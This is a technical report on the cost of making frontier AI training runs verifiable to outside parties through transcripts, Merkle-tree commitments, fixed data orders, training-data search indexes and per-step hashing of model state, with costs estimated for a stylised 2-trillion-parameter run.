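# The cost of logging a frontier AI training run so that others can verify it

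## What a training transcript is and what it is for

A training transcript is a record of how a developer trained an AI model. It contains the run's code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the model saved during training. Developers keep parts of this record for their own purposes, but the transcripts in this report are for an outside party who wants to test the developer's claims about the run. The *trainer* runs the training and keeps the transcript; much of the literature uses the term "prover" instead. The *verifier* checks the trainer's claims and could be a regulator, a foreign government, an auditor or another research group.

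Much of the interest in training transcripts comes from people who think about regulation and treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. It defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that raises one party's confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes the properties of a training run among the claims that parties may want to verify. It adds that many properties of the most capable models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, because the techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings are too weak. A record of the run offers indirect evidence about these properties. Because verification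 hardware on the chips would take some years to build and deploy, the board suggests that an incremental approach begin with other techniques, including cryptographic audit trails.

A verifier could use an authentic transcript to check several properties of a training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists the total computation, the content of the data (such as whether it includes code for exploiting security holes), the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. A rule could combine several of these. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have an aim unrelated to governments, which is to let readers of machine learning papers trust a reported run without repeating it.

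How much of this is realistic depends on the overhead. Shavit writes that trainers would accept an overhead of 1% on their computing budget much more easily than one of 20%, and that very strict verification can make parties less likely to comply.

### One training step

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it computes, and training is a search for good values for them. Software first splits the training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A *loss* function compares these probabilities with the actual next token and produces a single number, which is lower when the prediction is better.

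Training proceeds in steps, each of which uses one *batch* of data. The chips compute the loss on the batch and then its gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each weight then moves a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the plain form of this rule in roughly these terms:

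w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/b) · Σ ∂L(xᵢ)/∂w

Here w(t) stands for the weights at step t, the xᵢ are the b examples in the batch, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The rule averages over the batch, and this averaging causes most of the difficulty with forged records.

In practice, an *optimizer* adjusts the move using values it carries over from earlier steps. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. A newer optimizer, Muon, keeps one, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it for most of the parameters in the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The randomness in training comes from a *random seed*, a short number from which a program generates a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the initial weights and the shuffling of the data.

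The *training state* is everything needed to continue a run exactly: weights, optimizer values, seeds and position in the data. A *checkpoint* is a stored copy of the training state at one step. Someone who has only the weights can use the model but cannot resume the run where it stopped. The training state can also include weights from earlier steps. To calm sudden jumps in the loss, DeepSeek's engineers sometimes ran one part of the model with weights from several steps earlier, so an exact continuation would need those older weights too, or the values computed from them. They also rolled the run back a short way when a jump occurred. Rollbacks leave abandoned branches in a run's history, so a transcript has to show which branch led to the final model.

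The training state and the next batch almost completely determine the next state. They don't fully determine it because chips round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which can vary from one execution to the next. Shavit notes that two repetitions of the same updates gradually diverge for this reason. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level routines to get bitwise identical results. With or without such routines, a verifier can *replay* a stretch of training by re-running it from a checkpoint and comparing the outcome with the transcript. The cost of replay depends mainly on how far apart the checkpoints are.

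### Shavit's definition, and why the final weights are not enough

Shavit defines the transcript as a set of three things, T = {M, D, W}:

- M is the metadata needed to reproduce the run, including the settings, the random seed and the loss function.
- D is the ordered sequence of training batches.
- W is a collection of intermediate weights from the run. With an optimizer such as Adam, Shavit adds, the optimizer values belong here as well.

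Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the same three parts. They point out that trainers of large models already save checkpoints routinely, so part of W exists before anyone asks for it.

The definition comes with a standard for checking procedures. A procedure should accept a true transcript with high probability, finish within a set amount of computing time, and leave no practical way to construct a false transcript that passes. A false transcript is one that differs substantially from the original in its data or settings. Shavit assumes an opponent who knows the true transcript and may put more resources into the forgery than the original run required. No published procedure provably meets this standard. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics and concede that a check that uses little computing time will almost certainly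 miss a forgery that changes only a few data points.

If a trainer hands over only the final weights, the verifier has no record of how they were produced. The trainer can name any dataset, and the verifier has nothing to compare the claim with. Adding a little history does not help much, because some histories are trivial to fake. Choi and colleagues observe that a trainer can claim the run started at the final weights, which leaves no training to explain. Shavit's remedy is to require that the initial weights come from a known random generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

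Thudi and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the same weights can result from different datasets. A training step depends on its batch only through the average gradient, so a trainer can search for another batch with nearly the same average and log that one instead, without changing the weights. The paper demonstrates such substitutions on standard models and datasets. It is about "unlearning", the removal of a person's data from a trained model on request, and it concludes that even a complete record of the weights throughout training is not formal proof that a particular data point was not used.

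This objection applies to transcripts as well as to final weights. Even if a log contains every checkpoint, a trainer who can fill in the data column afterwards can substitute different data. Choi and colleagues answer this by having the trainer fix the data order and the seed before training begins. Nobody yet knows which weights the run will pass through, so the trainer can't search for a batch that matches them. They report that this rules out the forged transcripts known at the time. I think the answer is good as far as it goes, but it makes timing part of the evidence, since a record that the trainer fixed in advance is much more convincing than the same record assembled later.

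### Digests and Merkle trees

Trainers use a *hash function* to commit to a record without revealing it. The function turns data of any length into a short *digest* of fixed length, which is 32 bytes in the examples here. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) names SHA-256 and BLAKE3 as suitable functions. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same digest, or to work back from a digest to its input. If the input is easy to guess, however, anyone can hash their guesses and compare the digests. A trainer therefore adds a long random number before hashing something short, such as a list of settings.

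One digest for a whole dataset has a practical drawback, because a verifier who wants to check a single item would need all the others too. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The trainer hashes each item, then hashes the digests in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one digest remains, the *root*. Here is a tree over eight items, X0 to X7, where H is the hash function:

```
                        root
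                /                  \
           h0123                    h4567
          /      \                 /      \
       h01        h23           h45        h67
      /   \      /   \         /   \      /   \
    h0    h1   h2    h3      h4    h5   h6    h7
    |     |    |     |       |     |    |     |
    X0    X1   X2    X3      X4    X5   X6    X7
```

Suppose the verifier holds the root and the trainer wants to prove that X5 is item number 5. The trainer sends X5 along with three digests: h4, h67 and h0123. The verifier then computes

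1. h5 = H(5, X5)
2. h45 = H(h4, h5)
3. h4567 = H(h45, h67)
4. H(h0123, h4567), and compares the result with the root.

If the recomputed root matches the published root, X5 was in the tree at that position when the trainer published the root. The first hash covers both the item and its number, as in the notation of *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training. The other seven items stay private. The proof takes 96 bytes here and grows slowly with the number of leaves. A tree with 500,000 leaves needs 19 digests, or 608 bytes, because 2¹⁹ is just above 500,000.

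### Committing, retaining and disclosing

"Logging" a run can mean three different acts, and a trainer can do one without the others. *Committing* means publishing a digest of the data, which takes computing time for hashing. *Retaining* means keeping the data behind the digest, which takes storage. *Disclosing* means showing some of that data to the verifier, which uses bandwidth and reveals some of the trainer's secrets. *OVIG* separates the first two by putting only Merkle roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite, and keeping the checkpoints, optimizer values and training data elsewhere.

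A commitment is much less useful without the data behind it. Nobody can recover two trillion weights from a 32-byte digest, so if the trainer has deleted a checkpoint, its digest helps only a verifier who can recompute that checkpoint bit for bit. A commitment also does not show that the data are any good, since a trainer can commit to invented checkpoints as easily as to real ones. It only prevents the trainer from changing its account after learning the verifier's questions. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger with an entry for each step or checkpoint, containing the documents in the batch, the model's test results and a commitment to the weights. Each entry's hash depends on all the earlier ones, so changing one entry invalidates every later hash. According to the paper, this shows that the record is intact, but not that anyone carried out the training correctly.

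A trainer can disclose only part of a transcript, and need not give the verifier the data. In Shavit's procedure, the trainer at first supplies only hashes of the transcript. Later, the data and weights go into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. There the two parties confirm that the data and weights match the hashes, re-run parts of the training, and let only the result out. Scher and Thiergart also rely on a mutually trusted data centre for partial re-running, though they call it "a tall order".

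*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme in which scientists check one another's training runs, shows the order of the three acts. After each epoch (one pass through the dataset), the trainer hashes the epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and records the root on a ledger. A random draw then selects segments to check, using a value that did not exist when the root was recorded, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. If the draw came first, a dishonest trainer could compute only the drawn segments properly and make up the others. The trainer keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest, and the verifier checks each kept segment against the root and re-runs it.

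This greatly reduces storage, because the trainer never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments drawn so far. The reduction would not carry over directly to large language models, which typically pass through most of their data about once. For them an epoch is roughly the whole run, so the trainer would have to commit and draw at shorter intervals. Deletion is also permanent, so if a question about an undrawn segment comes up a year later, only the digest remains.

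### The reference run

Costs mean little without a definite run to attach them to. The *reference run* is a stylised pre-training run, pre-training being the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It has these settings:

- The model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active for any one token. Large models now commonly use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the weights.
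- The data come to 50 trillion tokens, in batches of 100 million tokens.
- The run lasts 100 days on about 35,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, and costs about $200 million.

The remaining figures are calculated, and calculated figures are marked "(arithmetic)" from here on. Dividing tokens by batch size gives 500,000 steps, which over 100 days is 17.3 seconds per step (arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total (arithmetic). Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, on 32,000 chips. At that speed, the reference run needs about 35,600 chips for 100 days (arithmetic). The price works out at roughly $2.40 per chip-hour (arithmetic) and excludes staff, failed experiments and later training phases.

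The total is close to one of Shavit's projections, 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations for a one-trillion-parameter model. Shavit estimates that run would take 1.47 million chip-days, compared with 3.5 million here (arithmetic). His figure is lower because his table assumes that each chip works at its full rated speed, which real training runs do not get near.

Behemoth is also the closest published match in size, with nearly 2 trillion parameters (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026). According to one researcher's notes, *llama 4*, Meta never released it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the closest in size among models with public weights. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model with an even larger batch.

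| Run | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active (arithmetic) | Tokens | Largest batch, in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 2 trillion | 400 billion | 20% | 50 trillion | 100 million | stylised |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | about 14% | over 30 trillion | – | *The Llama 4 Herd*; Meta |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% | 33 trillion | 94.4 million | *DeepSeek-V4* |
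| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3% | 17 trillion | 134 million | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |

The number of steps is not unusual either. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 600,000 steps for a model of only 0.9 billion parameters, with much smaller batches. Real runs are less uniform than the reference run, which keeps everything constant. DeepSeek's engineers started with small batches, which adds steps, and raised them to the maximum. They also lengthened the text sequences from about 4,000 tokens to a million during training.

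The most doubtful setting is the share of active parameters. The reference run's 20% is dense by current standards; Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a share below 3% for a model at the trillion-parameter scale. Computing costs depend on the number of active parameters, while checkpoint size depends on the total. At DeepSeek's ratio, a model with 2 trillion parameters would have about 61 billion active and need about one sixth of the computation for the same data, but its checkpoints would be just as large. Storage costs stated as a percentage of the reference run's $200 million are therefore too low for a very sparse model of the same size, perhaps by a factor of six.

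### Five logging levels

A trainer can keep a more or less detailed record of such a run. Five *logging levels* cover the range:

1. Commitments to the data, their order, the code, and the first and last weights.
2. Level 1, plus a digest of the training state at every step.
3. Level 2, plus a checkpoint about once a day.
4. Level 2, plus a checkpoint every 100 to 1,000 steps.
5. The full training state of every step.

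The number of steps between two retained checkpoints is the *checkpoint spacing*. Keeping one checkpoint a day in the reference run means a spacing of 5,000 steps (arithmetic). Some existing designs do not fit neatly into one level. Liu and Sharma's system writes a record for every step, as at level 2, but it hashes only a *sketch* of the weights, a small numerical summary that takes less compute than a hash of all the weights. They tested it on models of up to about 2 billion parameters, a thousandth the size of the reference run's model.

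Two additions can go with any level. The first is for the trainer to hash values computed within a step, such as the gradients, so that the verifier can compare the runs in finer detail than the state at the end of the step allows. The second is an *independent witness*, a record of the run from a device that the trainer does not control. Shavit, for example, proposes protected software on each chip that, at random moments, hashes the part of the weights in the chip's memory. This kind of witness addresses a problem that more detailed logging cannot solve, which is that a trainer may provide an honest transcript of one run and not disclose another.

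## Committing to the training data, its order and the code

At the lowest logging level, the trainer commits to the data, their order, the code and the initial weights before training begins. This takes very little compute, because the trainer only has to read everything once and hash it. Choosing what to hash is harder, because that choice determines which questions a verifier can later answer with little compute.

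### From raw text to one published value

Large language models usually train on sequences of fixed length, here 8,192 tokens. Documents rarely have exactly that length, so the software joins them end to end and cuts the result into pieces, which engineers call *packing*. One sequence may hold several short documents or a fragment of a long one. Before the reference run, the trainer would do the following:

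1. Tokenise the documents and pack them into sequences.
2. Hash each sequence, together with its number, as one leaf.
3. Build a Merkle tree over the leaves to get the data root.
4. Hash the code and settings, and the initial weights or the seed that generates them.
5. Hash these results together and publish the outcome in a place that dates it.

At 4 bytes per token, 50 trillion tokens take up 200 TB (arithmetic). They fill 6.1 billion sequences, whose digests take up 195 GB, or about twice that with the upper levels of the tree (arithmetic). To prove that a sequence is in the tree, the trainer sends the 33 kB sequence and 33 digests totaling about 1 kB (arithmetic). Assuming one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, hashing all the data takes 56 core-hours, compared with about 84 million chip-hours for the run itself (arithmetic).

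*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme for proving how a developer adapted an existing model. Besides the tokens, each leaf contains their source, their licence and a digest of the preprocessing. A packed sequence would need these details for each document in it.

The code and settings have to be complete enough for someone else to repeat a step. *OVIG* lists the optimizer, loss function, batch size, stopping rule, preprocessing, seeds, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, replace the code with a machine-readable description of one complete training step. They combine the parts like this, where ‖ means joining two strings:

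C = H( H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(initial weights) )

The specification stays private, since the verifier sees only its hash. The same authors propose adding a hash of promises about the run, such as a maximum number of operations or a limit on how much of the data a public filter may flag. The promised limits are public, so a verifier can hold the trainer to them during the run.

The value also needs a date. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with tampering in audio training data, suggests recording it in an append-only log and names three options: the version-control system git, Certificate Transparency (the public logs of website security certificates) and a blockchain. Git is the weakest of the three because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history unless other people hold copies. A trainer with a single known verifier can send the value directly to that verifier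 instead. In the paper's design, the training program also checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match, which helps protect the trainer against tampering by its own staff.

### The 2020 hash-tree scheme

Most of this procedure is already in a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, wanted to make it harder for an attacker to poison a model by slipping crafted examples into its training data and then lying about which data the run used. The hash tree has six groups of leaves:

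- metadata for reading the rest, such as the number of steps
- the model's architecture
- the training rule, including the loss function, optimizer, seeds and settings
- the number and hash of every training item
- the item numbers in the order of use
- the initial weights

The trainer signs the root. A verifier checks the signature, recomputes the root from the leaves, compares the training items with their hashes, and repeats the whole training to see whether it produces the final weights. Because that last check takes as much compute as the original run, Berghoff also describes a version with checkpoints in the tree, which lets the verifier repeat only parts of the training.

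Berghoff argues that the trainer can't lie about the data, because the leaves determine the result. This assumes that false data would lead to different weights, and the substitute batches of Thudi and colleagues cast doubt on that. The signature also shows only who signed the root, not when, and in the version with checkpoints the root can't be computed until the run is over. *OVIG* and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues deal with this by publishing a root for the data before training. No version of the tree shows whether the data are harmless. Berghoff points out that finding poisoned examples is a separate task, for which no reliable tool existed at the time.

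### One leaf per document, sequence, batch or shard

The trainer can hash units larger or smaller than a sequence. Large datasets are usually stored in files called *shards*, and hashing each shard takes the least work to set up. The table's figures are all calculated, assuming that documents average 1,000 tokens and shards are 10 GB.

| One leaf per | Leaves | Size of all leaf digests | Size of a proof | Data disclosed to prove one item |
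|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 50 billion | 1.6 TB | 1,152 bytes | 4 kB |
| Sequence | 6.1 billion | 195 GB | 1,056 bytes | 33 kB |
| Batch | 500,000 | 16 MB | 608 bytes | 400 MB |
| Shard | 20,000 | 640 kB | 480 bytes | 10 GB |

Even the largest storage overhead in the table is less than 1% of the 200 TB of data, so saving storage is not a good reason to choose large leaves. The last column matters more, because with one leaf per shard, a trainer who wants to prove something about one web page has to show the verifier 10 GB of other text.

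Giving each document its own leaf suits a publisher who asks about a particular book, but the model trains on sequences packed from documents, so the verifier would have to repeat the packing to connect documents with training steps. Using sequences as leaves avoids this, and if the trainer arranges them in training order, the tree also provides a digest for every batch. A batch holds about 12,200 sequences, which fit under 14 levels of the tree, and the 500,000 batches need another 19, so a proof still takes 33 digests (arithmetic).

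Berghoff recommends giving each node more than two children in parts of the tree where the verifier checks many leaves together. With four children per node, the tree takes up about a third less storage, but proofs grow to 51 digests, or 1.6 kB, because each level then contributes three digests (arithmetic). Neither effect is important at these sizes.

### Fixing the order in advance

Substitute batches are one reason to fix the data order before training. Choi and colleagues discuss another: a trainer who has seen the weights can reorder genuine data so that the updates push the weights in a direction the trainer wants.

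The trainer could commit to the data order by publishing the root of an explicit list of sequence numbers. At 8 bytes per entry, a list of 6.1 billion sequence numbers takes up 49 GB (arithmetic). A tree with its leaves in training order needs no list, but the trainer has to shuffle and write out all 200 TB before computing the root. A 32-byte random seed can replace the 49 GB list. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, anyone with the seed and the step number can work out which items belong in the batch.

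An order with an early date still leaves a gap. A trainer could carry out the real run in secret, search for an innocent dataset whose batches fit the weights it already has, publish a commitment to that dataset, and then pretend to start. The date would look right. Choi and colleagues close this gap by computing the seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training items, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn s into both the initial weights and the order of the items. If the trainer changes one bit of one item, it gets different initial weights and an unrelated order, so the weights from the secret run no longer fit. A verifier can recompute s from the items' hashes without seeing the items. The items at the end of the shuffled order are held out of training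 as test data, so the trainer cannot pick its own test data either.

This defence is unproven, and it would fail if someone learned to write training examples that push a model the same way whatever its current weights are. Choi and colleagues know of no such method. The number r also lets the trainer choose among about 4.3 billion seeds, which is far too few to find one that gives initial weights close to a chosen set of two trillion. A stricter scheme could remove this choice by mixing in a public random value that appears only after the commitment. That would also set an earliest possible start date for the run, because nobody could have computed the initial weights before the value appeared.

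Fixing the order does not stop a trainer from adding undeclared batches between the declared ones. Only replay or another check on the training itself can reveal them.

### Data that change during the run

Developers may change the mix of web text, code and mathematics partway through a run. If they plan the change in advance, the original commitment can cover it, because the generator that shuffles the data can also follow a schedule. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a looser alternative, in which the trainer commits to quotas, such as limits on each language's share, and proves that each pass through the data stays within them.

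An unplanned change calls for a dated addition to the commitment. The addition should contain the previously published value, the root of the new data, the step at which the new data come into use, and any new settings. Including the previous value links the additions into a chain that the trainer cannot alter without detection. The trainer should also record skipped batches and rollbacks in these additions, because both depart from the committed order. Choi and colleagues compute a new seed from each new dataset. With one addition per day, the trainer would publish 100 digests (3.2 kB) over the reference run, each covering 5,000 batches (arithmetic).

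Very small additions to the training data give little protection. When the trainer commits to an addition, it knows the current weights and could design the new data to suit them. The random order makes this hard because the trainer can't tell which sequences will end up in the same batch. If the addition is a single batch, the random order doesn't help, since the update depends on the average over the batch, regardless of the order within it. Choi and colleagues require each dataset to be large enough that nobody can find a convenient order by brute force, and a day's worth of data easily meets this requirement.

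The same reasoning applies to text that a model generates during the run. Before using this text, the trainer can commit to it, the prompts, the seed and a digest of the generating model's weights. A verifier could then regenerate a few samples to check where they came from, allowing for rounding differences. If the model in training produces the text and learns from it moments later, each addition to the commitment shrinks towards the text for a single training step. For this reason, Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method.

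### Proving that something was included

An inclusion proof shows that a sequence is at a given position in the committed data, but only replaying the training can show that the run used the sequence at that position.

Inclusion proofs also support claims about the whole dataset if the verifier picks the sequences at random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample to show that the share of flagged material stays below a limit. About 23,000 sequences, or 0.75 GB, are enough to show with 99% confidence that the true share is at most one percentage point above the share in the sample, whatever the size of the full dataset (arithmetic). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one.

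Sampling is a poor way to find rare material. If one sequence in a million contains something forbidden, the verifier has to open about 3 million sequences, or 98 GB, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one (arithmetic). If only one sequence in the whole dataset is forbidden, the verifier has to open half the dataset for an even chance of finding it.

### Proving that something was absent

To show that a text was not in the data, someone has to search all of them. Liu and Sharma, whose system answers both inclusion and exclusion queries, make this search possible with a *rolling fingerprint* for every window of L tokens:

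F(r) = d(r)·a^(L−1) + d(r+1)·a^(L−2) + … + d(r+L−1)  (mod p)

Here d(r) is the number of the token at position r, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. To move the window one position, the software subtracts the term for the token that leaves, multiplies by a, and adds the token that enters, so each new fingerprint takes only a few operations. To check whether a text is in the data, a verifier computes its fingerprints and looks for them in the list. Someone who knows a and p can construct a different text with the same fingerprint, so the system also stores a standard cryptographic digest of each batch to commit to the data.

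At 4 to 8 bytes per position, the fingerprints of the reference run take up 200 to 400 TB, one to two times the size of the data (arithmetic). Four bytes allow only 4.3 billion values, so each value would appear about 11,600 times among 50 trillion positions, and any query would match by chance (arithmetic). Four-byte fingerprints therefore work only if the list keeps its order and the verifier requires matches at several neighbouring positions. With 8 bytes, the chance of a false match is about 3 in a million per window (arithmetic).

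An ordered list also gives away the text if a and p are public. From two neighbouring fingerprints, anyone can calculate

F(r+1) − a·F(r) = d(r+L) − d(r)·a^L  (mod p)

and this depends only on the token that leaves the window and the one that enters. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a computer can try every possible leaving token and see which one gives a valid entering token. With 8-byte fingerprints there will almost always be just one answer. The trainer therefore has to guard such a list as carefully as the data.

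Other structures are much smaller. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) uses a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at zero. Hash functions pick a few bits for each item. Adding the item sets those bits to one, and a query checks whether they are set. The filter never misses an item that was added, but it sometimes reports one that wasn't. Marone and Van Durme add only non-overlapping pieces of 50 characters. Any passage of at least 99 characters from the data contains one whole piece, which a query finds by trying every starting position. The filter is about 3% of the size of the data and gives a false match for one piece in a thousand. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a code-writing model released with a 26 GB Bloom filter of its training data.

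The trainer can store fewer rolling fingerprints in the same way. Keeping only one for every 50th position cuts storage from 400 TB to 8 TB, but the shortest text that a search is certain to find grows from 50 tokens to 99 (arithmetic).

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead built a compressed index that finds strings of any length and is 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 TB in 50 days on one 128-processor machine. A suffix array, the older method, is about six times the size of the text. The table applies these ratios to the reference run, assuming four bytes of text per token and windows of 50 tokens.

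| Search structure | Size for the reference run (arithmetic) | Shortest text it is sure to find |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint at every position, 8 bytes | 400 TB | 50 tokens |
| Fingerprint at every 50th position, 8 bytes | 8 TB | 99 tokens |
| Bloom filter, as in Marone and Van Durme | 7 TB | 99 characters |
| Compressed index, as in Xu and colleagues | 88 TB | any length |
| Suffix array | 1,200 TB | any length |

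With all of these methods, a trainer can hide a document by leaving it out when building the index. Spot checks will rarely find one missing document, so a verifier who wants to be certain has to go through all the data anyway. In a data centre that both sides trust, a program could read the 200 TB once, recomputing the data root and searching for a list of forbidden strings. At the assumed 1 GB per second, each of these two jobs takes 56 core-hours (arithmetic). A complete search therefore takes little compute for a verifier with access to the data. An index is worth building when many queries will come later, or when the people making them aren't allowed to see the data.

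### Near-duplicates

A search of this kind shows only that a text does not appear word for word. Changing one comma changes the digest of the whole sequence. Searching by window is less sensitive to small edits, because one changed token affects only the windows that contain it. Xu and colleagues search training data for test questions this way. They measure the share of a question's 50-character strings that occur in the corpus, and call the question clean if the share is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. Small edits spread evenly through a text can still change every window, and a paraphrase or translation will usually leave no matches.

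Shorter windows catch more edited copies but also match common phrases. Marone and Van Durme studied a large part of the Pile, a public training dataset, and found that 79% of 10-character strings also occurred elsewhere, compared with 1.6% of 50-character strings. Searching for text is also safer than searching for tokens, because a tokeniser may split the same words differently depending on what comes before them. Xu and colleagues built their index on the bytes of the text.

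### Salts and deletion

Much training data comes from public web pages and is easy to guess, and every inclusion proof reveals a few digests of neighbouring data. The trainer should therefore add a secret random number, a *salt*, to each leaf before hashing, as in the commitments of *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*. Storing a separate 32-byte salt for each leaf would add 195 GB (arithmetic). If the trainer instead derives each salt from one secret key and the leaf's number, it needs to store only the 32-byte key, and disclosing one salt does not expose the others.

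Someone who holds only salted digests can't check whether a text is among them without the trainer's help. A Bloom filter that outsiders can query allows such checks, but it also lets anyone test guesses about the training data. Marone and Van Durme note that their filter makes it harder to reconstruct documents, because an attacker who has found one piece must guess the next 50 characters at once instead of one token at a time.

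Privacy law can require a developer to delete a person's data after committing to it. The developer can delete the text and its salt but keep the digest, which leaves the published root unchanged and the proofs for all other leaves valid. It must also delete the salt because anyone could recover a short personal record by guessing if its digest were not protected by a secret salt. If the developer derives its salts from a single key, it can regenerate a deleted salt as long as it has the key, so data that may have to be deleted later should have independently generated salts. Packing may also put different people's documents in the same sequence. To delete one document and still prove the rest, the developer can make each leaf the root of a small tree over the pieces in the sequence.

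Deleted data disrupts replay more than it disrupts the tree. A verifier can't exactly repeat a step if one of its 12,200 sequences is missing, and with one checkpoint a day, this affects a stretch of 5,000 steps. If 100 deletions fell at random over the run, about 63 of its 100 daily stretches would contain at least one (arithmetic). The verifier could repeat the step without the missing sequence and accept a small difference, but a dishonest trainer could exploit that tolerance.

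Deletions also need a record. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the developer commits to one list of hashes for the current training records and another for the deleted ones. With each update, the developer proves that no deleted record has returned and gives each person who asked for deletion a proof that their record is on the deleted list. Liu and Sharma consider this kind of cryptographic proof of training too slow for practical use. But the list of deleted hashes takes little compute by itself, and a trainer could publish its root as another dated addition. A verifier could then tell a lawful gap in the data from one that appeared just before an inspection.

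## Hashing the model state while training runs

A commitment to the data and initial weights fixes a run's inputs but doesn't record the model's state at any later step. From logging level 2 upwards, the trainer also records a digest of the training state after every step. In the reference run this state is 24 TB, at 12 bytes per parameter: four for the weight and four for each of Adam's two running averages (arithmetic). Hashing 24 TB every 17 seconds adds little to the cost of the run, but making the digests checkable afterwards adds far more.

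### From shards to a chain

No chip holds the whole training state. The training software splits it into shards, and each chip can hash the shard that is already in its memory. The procedure for step t is:

1. Chip number i hashes its shard together with the step number and its own number, which gives d(t,i) = H(t ‖ i ‖ shard).
2. The chips send their 32-byte digests to one machine, which builds a Merkle tree over them and gets the root R(t).
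3. The machine adds the root to a hash chain, C(t) = H( C(t−1) ‖ R(t) ‖ B(t) ). Here B(t) is the digest of the batch, and C(0) is the commitment that the trainer published before training.
4. At fixed intervals, the trainer publishes the newest value of the chain, its *head*.

Each head depends on every earlier root, so after publishing a head, the trainer can't change any earlier step. The trainer can still change the steps since the last published head. With one head per hour, that is up to 208 steps, and the heads for the whole run take up 77 kB (arithmetic).

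The weights and optimizer values change only at the end of each 17-second step, so hashing can run while the chips compute the loss and the gradient, which takes most of the step. The hashing has to finish before the next update or work from a copy.

Tying the leaves of the tree to chips makes later comparison difficult, because a verifier who re-runs a step on 1,000 chips has different shards from a trainer with 35,000, and the trainer may rearrange its own shards after a hardware failure. It is safer to define each leaf by its place in the model, such as a fixed block of a named weight matrix. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) partly does this. Its software signs models and datasets directly in GPU memory and can compute a digest for each layer as well as one for the whole model. The layer digests also show which layers a developer changed when adapting the model later.

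### What this costs in the reference run

Hashing a 24 TB state every 17.3 seconds means processing 1.4 TB per second across the whole cluster. With 35,000 chips, each chip hashes only about 40 MB per second, or one 686 MB shard per step. Some layouts keep several copies of the weights, but the hashing can be divided among them, so the load per chip need not rise.

The output is small too. The 500,000 roots total 16 MB, and keeping all 35,000 shard digests from every step takes 560 GB (arithmetic). The shard digests are worth keeping because a trainer with only the roots would have to regenerate the whole state before proving anything about one shard. Storing the states themselves would take 12 million TB (arithmetic). A trainer can therefore hash every step of a run without having the storage to keep every state.

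### How fast the hash functions are

SHA-256 processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes, and each block needs the result of the one before, so a single large file can use only one processor core. Gan and Ghodsi describe this problem in Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, this way on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Separate blocks can instead be hashed in parallel and their digests combined in a tree. Gan and Ghodsi report that their GPU version authenticated models up to 269 times faster than the CPU baseline.

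BLAKE3 builds such a tree internally. Fatunmbi and Gandhi (2026, *VaultxGPU*) moved a program that uses BLAKE3 to a GPU, where it ran in 45 seconds, compared with 2,688 seconds on one CPU thread. The GPU was also faster than their best CPU configuration, which used 384 threads. Their program fills disks with hashes for a blockchain and spends part of its time sorting them, so the result shows that BLAKE3 suits GPUs but doesn't measure its throughput on large files.

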